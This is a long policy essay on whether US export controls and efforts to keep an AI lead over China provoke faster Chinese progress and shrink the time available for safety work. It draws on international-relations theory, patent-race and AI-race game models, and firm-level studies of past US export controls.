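# Whether seeking a lead in AI speeds up rivals and shrinks the margin for safety

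## The argument for a lead and the objection that it defeats itself

American companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies are some months behind them. The US government has tried for years to preserve that lead, mainly by restricting what American firms and their suppliers may sell to China. Supporters' reasons include military strength and fear of what an authoritarian state might do with powerful AI. They also argue that a comfortable lead gives a country time to slow down and make its systems safe, which it wouldn't have with a rival close behind. Critics reply that the policy defeats itself, because US pressure pushes China to work harder, produce its own supplies and catch up sooner.

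The two camps can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Around the start of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones and reported training them at far lower cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up, because engineers short of chips had learned to use them well. Within days, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

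The same thing happened in April 2026, when DeepSeek released its V4 model. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took V4's distance from the American frontier as a sign that controls were working. *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter post, took V4 as a sign that they had failed. The two also disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. According to the newsletter, DeepSeek trained it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, while McGuire cites US officials who say DeepSeek used smuggled chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used.

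### The case for a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a lead by comparing two imagined futures. In one, Washington has tightened its controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models, and the best American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese systems trail by only a few months. Anthropic worries that in the closer race, companies on both sides would release models without proper testing, and governments would hold back from regulating them for fear of losing ground. It also doubts that Chinese labs would do the missing safety work. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

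Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to use the time a lead provides for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, treats lead time as a limited resource for safety work. In one plan, the US government secures one to three years for this work. In a less favorable one, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains how this becomes an argument for controls: if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the US can accept them only if China slows down too.

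However, the leader would not have to slow down. American officials often cite the race with China as a reason to hurry. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. A government that thinks this way could hold a two-year lead and use none of it to improve safety.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, as the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian pointed out in remarks reported by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Jensen Huang argued that tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance, and his company, Nvidia, sells chips.

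### Chips, controls and months

Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI models. Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips working together, and for more than a decade models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more chips. Labs also need compute to serve customers and to run experiments that help researchers find better methods. Talent and data matter too, but they are harder to control because people move and data is easy to copy. Governments have some say over where advanced chips go because chips are physical goods, and only a handful of firms in the US and allied countries can make the best ones or the machines that produce them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap.

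An export control is a rule that forbids selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Despite these rules, smugglers carry chips into China, and until late 2026 Chinese developers could legally rent American chips in data centres outside China, because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours controls, acknowledges these gaps and describes the aim as raising China's costs and slowing it down.

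Lead-seeking, meaning policy to widen or keep a lead, combines controls with faster AI development at home. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history in the Cairo Review, describes the two coming together in Washington in the early 2020s and treats the sweeping controls of October 2022 as the first big attempt to slow China's AI. The older measures in the list below had other aims, but they are evidence of how China responds. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, gives dates for most of the chip rules, and Rhodium Group describes the newest.

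- **June 2007:** The Commerce Department requires licences for a range of goods bound for military use in China.
- **2019:** Washington begins restricting chipmaking equipment and puts Huawei on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.
- **May 2020:** A presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers whom officials tie to institutions serving China's military.
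- **October 2022:** Commerce restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and tightens the rules in each of the next three years.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration caps compute exports to most countries; the Trump administration later rescinds the caps.
- **August 2025:** President Trump authorises licensed sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip.
- **September 2025:** Commerce extends the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed firms, then suspends the extension in November.
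- **December 2025:** Trump agrees to sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip.
- **April 2026:** The White House accuses Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- **November 2026:** Commerce closes the overseas rental route.

People usually measure the American lead in months, by counting how long before the best Chinese model reached its score on some test an American model first did as well. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score on 23 April, which makes the lead six months. Estimates based on other tests differ. In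 the spring of 2026, McGuire put the lead at about seven months, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two or three.

The margin for safety, as distinct from the lead, is the time a leader could spend slowing down for safety work before the rival catches up. In the simplest case, the rival keeps its pace, and a leader six months ahead has a margin of six months if it stops completely or a year if it drops to half speed. But the rival's pace may depend on the leader's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they draw from the US through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. To the extent that they depend on American progress, a pause in America would slow them too, and the margin would be longer than the lead. *Can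 the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) goes further and argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much compute, which matters more as AI takes over research. On that view, a delay of a few months would do the leader little harm.

### Four claims, each of which can fail

The objection that seeking a lead defeats itself holds only if China's leaders see the policy as a threat, they respond with more effort than they would have made anyway, the extra effort works, and China gains more from it than the policy took away. If any of these conditions fails, the policy doesn't defeat itself, though it may still be a bad policy for other reasons.

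There is decent evidence for the first claim. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, apply the security dilemma, an idea from international relations, to AI. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety look like aggression to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Chinese officials do talk this way. Stan reported that when Amodei, a businessman, wrote a blog post in September 2026 urging slower AI development and a ban on chip sales to China, the commerce ministry in Beijing called it proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But official statements are also aimed at foreign audiences, and a government that already expected American hostility may learn nothing new from one more rule.

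Most of the disagreement is over the second claim. Nobody doubts that China spends heavily on chips, but the objection holds only if China spends more, or pushes harder, than it would have with American chips freely on sale. FDD points out that Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and included self-sufficiency in chips in its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, whereas US controls on semiconductors took shape only after 2019. So the controls can't have started the drive for self-reliance, though they could have strengthened it. We can't tell from the 2015 plan how many Chinese companies would have gone along with it while they could still buy from Nvidia. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's self-sufficiency efforts, but someone who badly wants the chips would say that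 anyway.

The argument requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. The order of events can't provide that estimate, but both sides rely on it. Asia Society observes that the lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. The controls may have backfired, or smuggling and distillation may have narrowed a lead that would have vanished without the controls. In late November 2026, the same kind of reasoning was used to support the opposite conclusion. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed delays in flagship Chinese models to measures that included an American rule less than a month old, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of a nine-month gap. But large models take months to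 prepare and run late for many reasons.

Better methods exist, but each has flaws. A researcher can extend China's earlier spending trend and look for a break, or compare a technology that Washington restricted with a similar one that it left alone. The comparison can mislead because officials tend to restrict firms and technologies that already worry them, and those might have grown fast anyway.

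Even if China did try harder, more spending wouldn't automatically produce more chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Brookings, however, argues that the shortage of chips is leading Chinese engineers to learn to train models efficiently. Once China makes leading chips of its own, which Brookings considers inevitable, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. Anthropic answers that finding efficient methods also takes compute, because it requires experiments.

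Much of this depends on timing. Even a supporter such as Tarun Chhabra, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, talks about controlling chipmaking technology until China can make it at home. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies by 2028. If that's right, the third claim fails for the critical years, because a Chinese chip industry that matures in the mid-2030s would come too late to matter much. The claim is stronger if AI progresses more slowly.

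The fourth claim is about the balance. Rhodium Group projects the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies. If Washington lets China rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio is 5 to 1 if China's chip industry does poorly and 3 to 1 if it does well. Under strict controls, the ratios are 17 to 1 and 5 to 1. The objection is strongest if controls alone make the difference between a weak Chinese chip industry and a strong one. In that case, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, but strict controls would have given the US a wider advantage in the meantime, with a ratio of 12 to 1 in 2027, about double what it would otherwise be. For the policy to defeat itself on these figures, China's chip industry would have to do better than in Rhodium's strong case, or the harm to the US position would have to come after 2030.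 However, a lead in compute isn't the same as a lead in models, and the figures leave out American chipmakers' lost sales.

The objection is hard to establish because it depends on all four claims being true. A reader who gives the first claim a 75% chance, and each later claim a 75% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 32% chance.

### Leakage and retaliation

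Those four claims concern provoked effort, which is only one of three ways a lead can erode. Another is leakage from the leader. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. The release still showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model out four months later. DeepSeek may well have been working on the idea already, so the case is suggestive at best. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often pulls competitors along, but they grant that some leads last. Competitors have been unable for decades to match the machines that print the most advanced chips, because making them depends on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a published paper. Writing about competition between companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that "being ahead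 also accelerates the field".

Leakage is also a problem for some critics of controls. Brookings would have the US stay ahead by advancing faster instead of slowing China down, but faster progress would give the US more to leak. In the extreme case, the technology is stolen. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American labs are so poorly defended that China could steal an AI system able to do research by itself, which would leave the US with no lead to use for safety.

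The remaining channel is retaliation. China can withhold things that American industry needs, above all rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Even if Chinese AI doesn't improve, this can raise costs in the US or make Washington reluctant to enforce its own rules. Rhodium Group thinks American policy will most likely follow a muddled course between strict controls and open trade, partly because officials fear what Beijing would do in return. China, meanwhile, would continue its drive for self-reliance.

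## What theory predicts about how a rival responds

Political scientists studying arms races and economists studying companies that compete for patents have long asked whether pressure makes a rival try harder. Their work bears mainly on the second of the four claims, that China responds to American policy with effort it wouldn't have made otherwise.

### Why defensive steps alarm others

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma. A householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States have fewer harmless options because most of what protects them could also threaten other states. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

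Governments make the problem worse when they misread each other. A government that knows its own aims are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, so it takes objections as a sign of guilt. At a Senate hearing in 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson quoted the Bible in reply to the idea that the new NATO treaty might threaten anyone: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." An American official could easily take Beijing's complaints about chip controls the same way. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s, who partly blamed misunderstanding for the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and tried to satisfy him.

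The dilemma is more severe when a state would lose more by holding back while its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. People now disagree about AI in much the same way. If the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, could dominate all the others, then neither Washington nor Beijing can safely wait. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies and armed forces, being a few months late does much less harm.

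Jervis also asks whether weapons make attacking easier than defending, and whether a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The possible answers combine to give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but rivals can be secure at the same time |
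| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed | Safest |

AI probably belongs in the top row. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are so entangled that inspectors could tell them apart only by learning a country's military and economic secrets. The column is harder to determine. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a worry that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, making a disarming first strike possible. James Fearon, in the 2025 collection, thinks defenders could defeat such a system with decoys and unpredictable movements, and he points out that the attacker could never test it realistically. Even if he is right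 about the technology, stability depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller notes in the same collection. A government that wrongly feared for its nuclear deterrent would still have a motive to act.

### Provocation and weakness

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two ways in which a policy towards a rival can backfire. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarise both. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival and expects better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The state decides it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the brink of war this way. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions and expects better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the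 state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it. A spiral calls for conciliation and perceived weakness calls for firmness, so a government that misjudges which situation it is in will make it worse.

How a rival responds depends largely on whether it wants more than it admits. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, or Chinese officials publicly talking or acting as if they were in a race. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into joining it, as the spiral model would predict. But their evidence is about public behaviour, and a government racing in secret might look much the same from outside.

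Other facts support the deterrence model. MIT OpenCourseWare warns against conceding resources that help a rival take more later, and AI chips are a good example because a lab can use them for years. Concessions to a strong state are also riskier than concessions to a weak one, because a strong state is more likely to think its threats produced them. If Washington relaxed a chip rule after Beijing threatened to withhold rare earths, Beijing could reasonably conclude that threats work.

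Both models are about a rival's intentions, but an export control also reduces what the rival can do. Even if the spiral model is right about China's reaction, the control could still leave China further behind.

### How hard a follower tries

Economists have studied a simpler kind of race, in which companies spend money on research and the first to succeed wins a patent. Two papers from 1987 shaped this work: *Dynamic R&D Competition*, by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, and *Racing with Uncertainty*, by Christopher Harris and John Vickers. In both, luck affects how quickly each company advances, and the companies adjust their effort as the race goes on. The leader works harder than the follower, and the two compete most intensely when they are close. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a company must complete two steps to win the patent, and if a follower that is one step behind draws level,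 both companies speed up.

Research costs money whether or not it succeeds, and it pays only if it changes who wins. A company far behind will probably lose even if it doubles its budget, so it saves the money. A company almost level with its rival has reason to keep spending, because a little more work could decide the outcome. In AI, a large lead could therefore discourage China, while a small one would keep it working as fast as it can. But the theory doesn't specify how many months count as large.

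Models of patent races also fit AI imperfectly. A patent race has one prize and a finish line, but an AI company that comes second can still sell its model, especially if it's cheaper, and can learn from whatever the leader releases. Governments have reasons to continue after a company would quit, because they fear depending on a hostile supplier as well as losing. A big American lead might persuade a Chinese company to stop training frontier models, the most capable of their time, without changing how much Beijing spends on chip factories.

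Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close contest is a reason to stop racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might as well run, but two runners who start level would both do better to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib also consider the case where AI eventually speeds up economic or military growth, so that each extra step ahead is worth more than the one before. In that case, a country that is already winning has good reason to invest more, but two nearly level countries gain little from their next investment, particularly when each can match the other.

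The patent models give a different result because the companies in them can't agree to call off the race. Close rivals have the most to gain from a truce, but without one they also have the strongest reasons to speed up. Which they do depends on whether each can trust the other to stop.

### Who cuts corners

A rival can also respond by taking more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a mathematical game in which two states compete for a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from one to three, and both have the same fixed chance of moving up a level in every round. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms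 both states. A weaker version, which it understands better, is safer. At level three the technology carries no risk.

The winner scores 0, the loser scores −e, and both states score −1 if there is a disaster. The variable e, named enmity in the paper, measures how much a state minds losing to this particular rival. It is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

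Suppose one state is at level two and the other at level one. The follower can compete immediately only by deploying the most advanced thing it has, at full risk. If it reached level two, it could deploy something equally powerful that it understood better, at a lower risk. Catching up can therefore make a follower more careful. The result depends on e × p, where p is the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race in a given round, through either victory or disaster. For a range of other settings, and assuming the two states settle on the least dangerous pattern available, there are three cases:

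- If e × p is no more than twice the reduced risk, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.
- If e × p is somewhat higher, the follower still waits, and the danger is greater when the two are level.
- If e × p is above a further threshold, the follower gambles, and the danger is greater when one state is behind.

The worst position is therefore to have a bitter rival that is behind but can still win, because a rival with no realistic chance gives up and one that has caught up can be somewhat cautious. Chinese labs with models a few months behind the American frontier look more like capable followers than hopeless ones, though the model isn't precise enough to classify them.

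The formula also shows how a chip control could have opposing effects. It might lower p by leaving China with less computing power, but raise e by increasing hostility. If e rose from 0.4 to 0.6, p would have to fall by a third to leave the product unchanged. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire, which matters to anyone who wants a lead in order to do more of it. In one of their examples, with e at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Slightly above that, the follower prefers to wait. Safety work that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore lead the follower to deploy instead of waiting, making a disaster more likely overall. Large enough improvements do reduce the danger, and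 lowering enmity never increases it.

A serious limitation of the game is that it fixes the pace of research, so it can't show whether pressure makes a rival advance faster, only what the rival does with the technology it has. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a follower could give up, effort and corner-cutting would peak just before it gave up. If so, a policy meant to force China out of the race might first have to go through the race's most dangerous period. They warn against using their results as a guide to widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

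### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the strongest case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. The title refers to proposals for an American programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

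If both assumptions are true, China has strong reasons to stop an American project before it finishes, by sabotage or even a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the US might avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have no rival to race. The US might keep its progress secret, which they think unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres. Or China might hold off because it expected to win. In that case the two countries would be nearly level, and the leader would lack the spare time for safety that was supposed to justify racing.

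They describe two more dangers. An advantage big enough to defeat every existing army would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled such a system could also overpower the rest of their own country, so American democracy might not survive even if the United States won.

The argument applies only to racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a broad technological advantage without doing so, which means a case against a crash programme isn't automatically a case against chip controls. The danger of war is also open to question. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely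 if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A common reply is that China may race whatever the United States does, in which case American restraint would simply hand it the victory. Katzke and Futerman answer with game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back provided the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but the argument needs this order.)

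With these numbers, a country doesn't need much trust in the other side to justify holding back. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above about 11%. But if mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, q has to be above 50%. The conclusion depends heavily on how bad both governments think a race would be.

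That is also the weak point of the answer. A government that thought it could easily control superintelligence, or that cared more about dominance than safety, would prefer to race even if its rival held back. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections could help if each side is racing mainly out of fear of the other, but they wouldn't change the mind of a government that wants to race anyway.

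Some defenders of lead-seeking can't consistently give this reply, because they hope that a lead will persuade Beijing to give up. If China would make the same effort whatever Washington did, then American controls can't have provoked that effort, but a large American lead couldn't discourage it either.

### How a lead can widen and then narrow

An invented example shows why a policy can look successful for years and still backfire. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress every month, and the rival starts 7 months behind and moves at the same pace. A control then cuts the rival's pace to 0.8 months of progress per month for three years. The gap grows by 0.2 months every month, reaching 14.2 months by the end of the three years.

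During those three years, the rival has been building its own chip industry. From month 36, that industry raises the rival's pace to 1.15, and the gap shrinks by 0.15 months every month. After another 48 months, seven years from the start, the gap is back to 7 months, and it keeps shrinking if nothing else changes.

The value of the control depends on when the leader needs the margin for safety. If the crucial period comes three years in, the control has doubled the gap. If it comes ten years in, the gap is 1.6 months, instead of the 7 months it would have been without the control. At seven years, the leader is already slightly worse off than at the start because the rival is moving faster. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would catch up in about six months instead of seven.

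The dates are very sensitive to the rival's later pace:

| Rival's pace after month 36 | Further months until the gap is back to 7 | Total time from the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.05 | 144 | 15 years |
| 1.10 | 72 | 9 years |
| 1.15 | 48 | 7 years |
| 1.30 | 24 | 5 years |

A change from 1.05 to 1.15 would be hard to detect in real data, especially in the first year or two, but it moves the break-even point eight years earlier.

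The example also assumes that the control caused the rival's later speed-up. Suppose instead that the rival had always planned to build its own chip industry and would have reached a pace of 1.15 at month 36 anyway. Without the control, the rival would have caught up by about the seventh year. With the control, the leader is still 7 months ahead at that point, and at every date after the third year its lead is 7.2 months larger than it would have been. The gap rises and falls in the same way whether or not the control caused the speed-up. The firms hit by earlier US controls provide some evidence for distinguishing the two cases.

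## Earlier US controls and the Chinese firms they hit

Testing whether an export control made Chinese companies try harder requires comparing them with similar companies that escaped it. Such companies rarely exist, because officials target the goods and firms that worry them most. A US rule from June 2007 came close to allowing a fair comparison, and *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to produce the best evidence so far that controls make companies try harder.

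### The 2007 rule

The "China Military Catch-All Rule" covered certain goods with both civilian and military uses. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put the goods to military use. Many couldn't work out their customers' ties to the military, so they stopped selling to anyone who looked risky.

The Commerce Department's draft of July 2006 listed 77 categories of goods. Officials reviewed the list after public objections and dropped 18. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Both groups bought American goods that officials had considered controlling, but the rule affected only the first. The researchers subtracted the second group's change after 2007 from the first group's, which cancels out anything that affected both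 equally, such as the 2008 financial crisis or China's general boom in patents.

| Outcome for importers of controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---:|
| Controlled goods bought from the US | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods bought from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development (R&D) | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
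| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Other foreign suppliers didn't make up for the lost American goods. The importers soon did more research and were still patenting more in 2013, when the data end. They also filed more patents in fields unrelated to the controlled goods, so they were doing more than replacing what they could no longer buy.

The largest figure in the study is a 361% rise in patent applications related to the controlled goods by Chinese companies that supplied the affected importers. That rise is from a very low base. The increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, which implies roughly one application a year for every 50 suppliers before the rule and one for every 11 afterwards. The study could also exaggerate the effect, because the tax records that identify suppliers begin only in 2014 and the researchers applied that year's list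 to the whole period. A company that won customers because it had developed a substitute would be counted as if it had been their supplier all along.

A more general worry is that officials chose the 18 dropped categories based on each product's military value, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere, rather than at random. Importers of the controlled goods may therefore have been closer to China's defence industry. In 2006 Beijing adopted a long-term plan to promote home-grown technology. If more of the plan's money went to these importers, the study's estimates would wrongly attribute the effects of that money to the American rule.

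Two findings count against this explanation. R&D and patenting in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2007. Private firms also accounted for the increase, whereas a state programme would probably have favoured state-owned ones. The sample, however, has too few state-owned firms to show much about them. But when the researchers paired each importer with a single firm that closely resembled it, the increase in patents was still statistically significant while the increase in R&D spending was not. The study's evidence that the rule led to more patents is therefore stronger than its evidence that the rule raised research budgets by half.

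### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List names companies instead of goods. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company almost anything that falls under American export rules, and for most listed Chinese firms, officials by default refuse to grant one.

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared 149 Chinese companies listed by the US Commerce Department with similar unlisted ones. They found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020.

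Albertson and colleagues suggest three reasons why losing American supplies may cut a company's sales by more than half. Its products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid a blacklisted company, or it may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. They found no significant effect on profits or solvency, so the typical firm shrank but survived. Their method partly guarantees that result because it includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing. Leaving out companies that collapsed sooner could make the list look less harmful than it is. The list could also look more harmful than it is, because the data can't show whether a listed company moved some of its business to a new affiliate that wasn't on the list.

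Several studies found that listed firms spent more on R&D relative to their assets, but that ratio can also rise because a firm's assets have shrunk. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) looked at the spending itself and found no significant change, while assets fell. If a company's assets shrink by 36% and its research budget stays the same, its R&D as a share of assets rises by 56%. Maintaining the budget still takes some determination, and the Chinese government helped. Firms facing a presumption of refusal received more subsidies after listing, while those with a better chance of getting licences built up stocks of goods.

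Huawei, which Washington listed in May 2019, is the usual example of a company that responded to American pressure by investing more. Hayakawa and Yang report that its R&D spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. That is average growth of about 19% a year before the listing and, despite a 30% jump in 2019, about 12% a year after it. The listing may still have made Huawei try harder than it otherwise would have, because a company that lost as many sales as Huawei did would normally cut its research. But record budgets alone don't prove this, because Huawei's spending was already on course to reach record levels.

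*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a careful World Bank study, found that firms the Commerce Department listed between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9% fewer patents than similar unlisted firms, and 14% fewer after adjusting for quality by how often later patents cited them. Companies that had worked with American inventors accounted for the entire decline. Those without American partners filed at least as many patents as before, and by some measures more. Companies with the largest stocks of good patents also suffered less. Listing seems to have done much of its damage by breaking up research partnerships, although firms with American partners may also have relied more on American parts.

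### More patents, but worse ones

Other researchers have found that listed firms file more patents under export controls, not fewer. They used different samples and periods, so the disagreement isn't surprising. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) covers 2,891 manufacturers on China's stock exchanges between 2015 and 2023. Those under export controls applied for many more patents, but their rate of fast-track approval, which the study uses as a sign of quality, fell. The study also cites *Innovation's False Spring* (2025), in which Kang, Ma, Xie and Zhong found more patents, but of lower quality, in high-tech industries and basic science.

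Companies have reasons to inflate their patent counts. Local governments in China used to subsidise patent applications, which encouraged weak ones, and a company under American sanctions may want to show Beijing that government support is producing results. Patents have also become a poorer guide to progress across China, not just at sanctioned companies. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese patents have become narrower and less innovative over time.

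This weakens the 2007 result but doesn't overturn it. When Liu and colleagues counted only the applications that China's patent office later granted, those had increased too. So the rise wasn't just in hopeless applications, although a valid patent can still be unimportant.

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* found that the quality of Chinese patents fell mainly at state-owned companies and in technologies that Beijing's industrial policy doesn't favour. Chips are among the technologies it favours most, so these findings don't justify assuming that Chinese chip patents are mostly low-quality. Speed of approval is also a crude measure of quality. Citations would be better, but recent patents haven't had time to collect many.

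### Need, money and the rest of the industry

An importer that lost a few American products under the 2007 rule kept nearly all its sales, so it had both a reason to develop replacements and the money to do it. A company on the Entity List has an even stronger reason, but it may have lost half its revenue and its American research partners. Tariffs take away customers but leave foreign supplies alone, and *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents. Nobody has tested the three policies side by side, but the results fit the idea that companies innovate under pressure when they can still pay for it.

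Each study measures the difference between firms that a policy hit and firms it missed, so none of these figures describes China as a whole. Sometimes the policy affects both groups. If a listed company loses an order worth 100 million yuan to an unlisted Chinese rival, Chinese industry has lost nothing, but if the rival is in the comparison group, the measured gap between them grows by 200 million yuan. The 2007 study could err in the other direction. If the affected importers hired engineers away from the comparison firms, the move would look like new effort, although China had no more engineers than before.

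The evidence on whole industries is limited and partly contradictory. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) report in a very preliminary draft, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, that unlisted firms importing the same goods as listed ones increased their R&D and patenting, and that the listed firms' Chinese suppliers became more profitable. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that unlisted firms working in the same technologies as listed ones filed fewer patents, as did firms in fields that build on those technologies. They also found that patenting rose modestly in the fields whose inventions the listed firms draw on.

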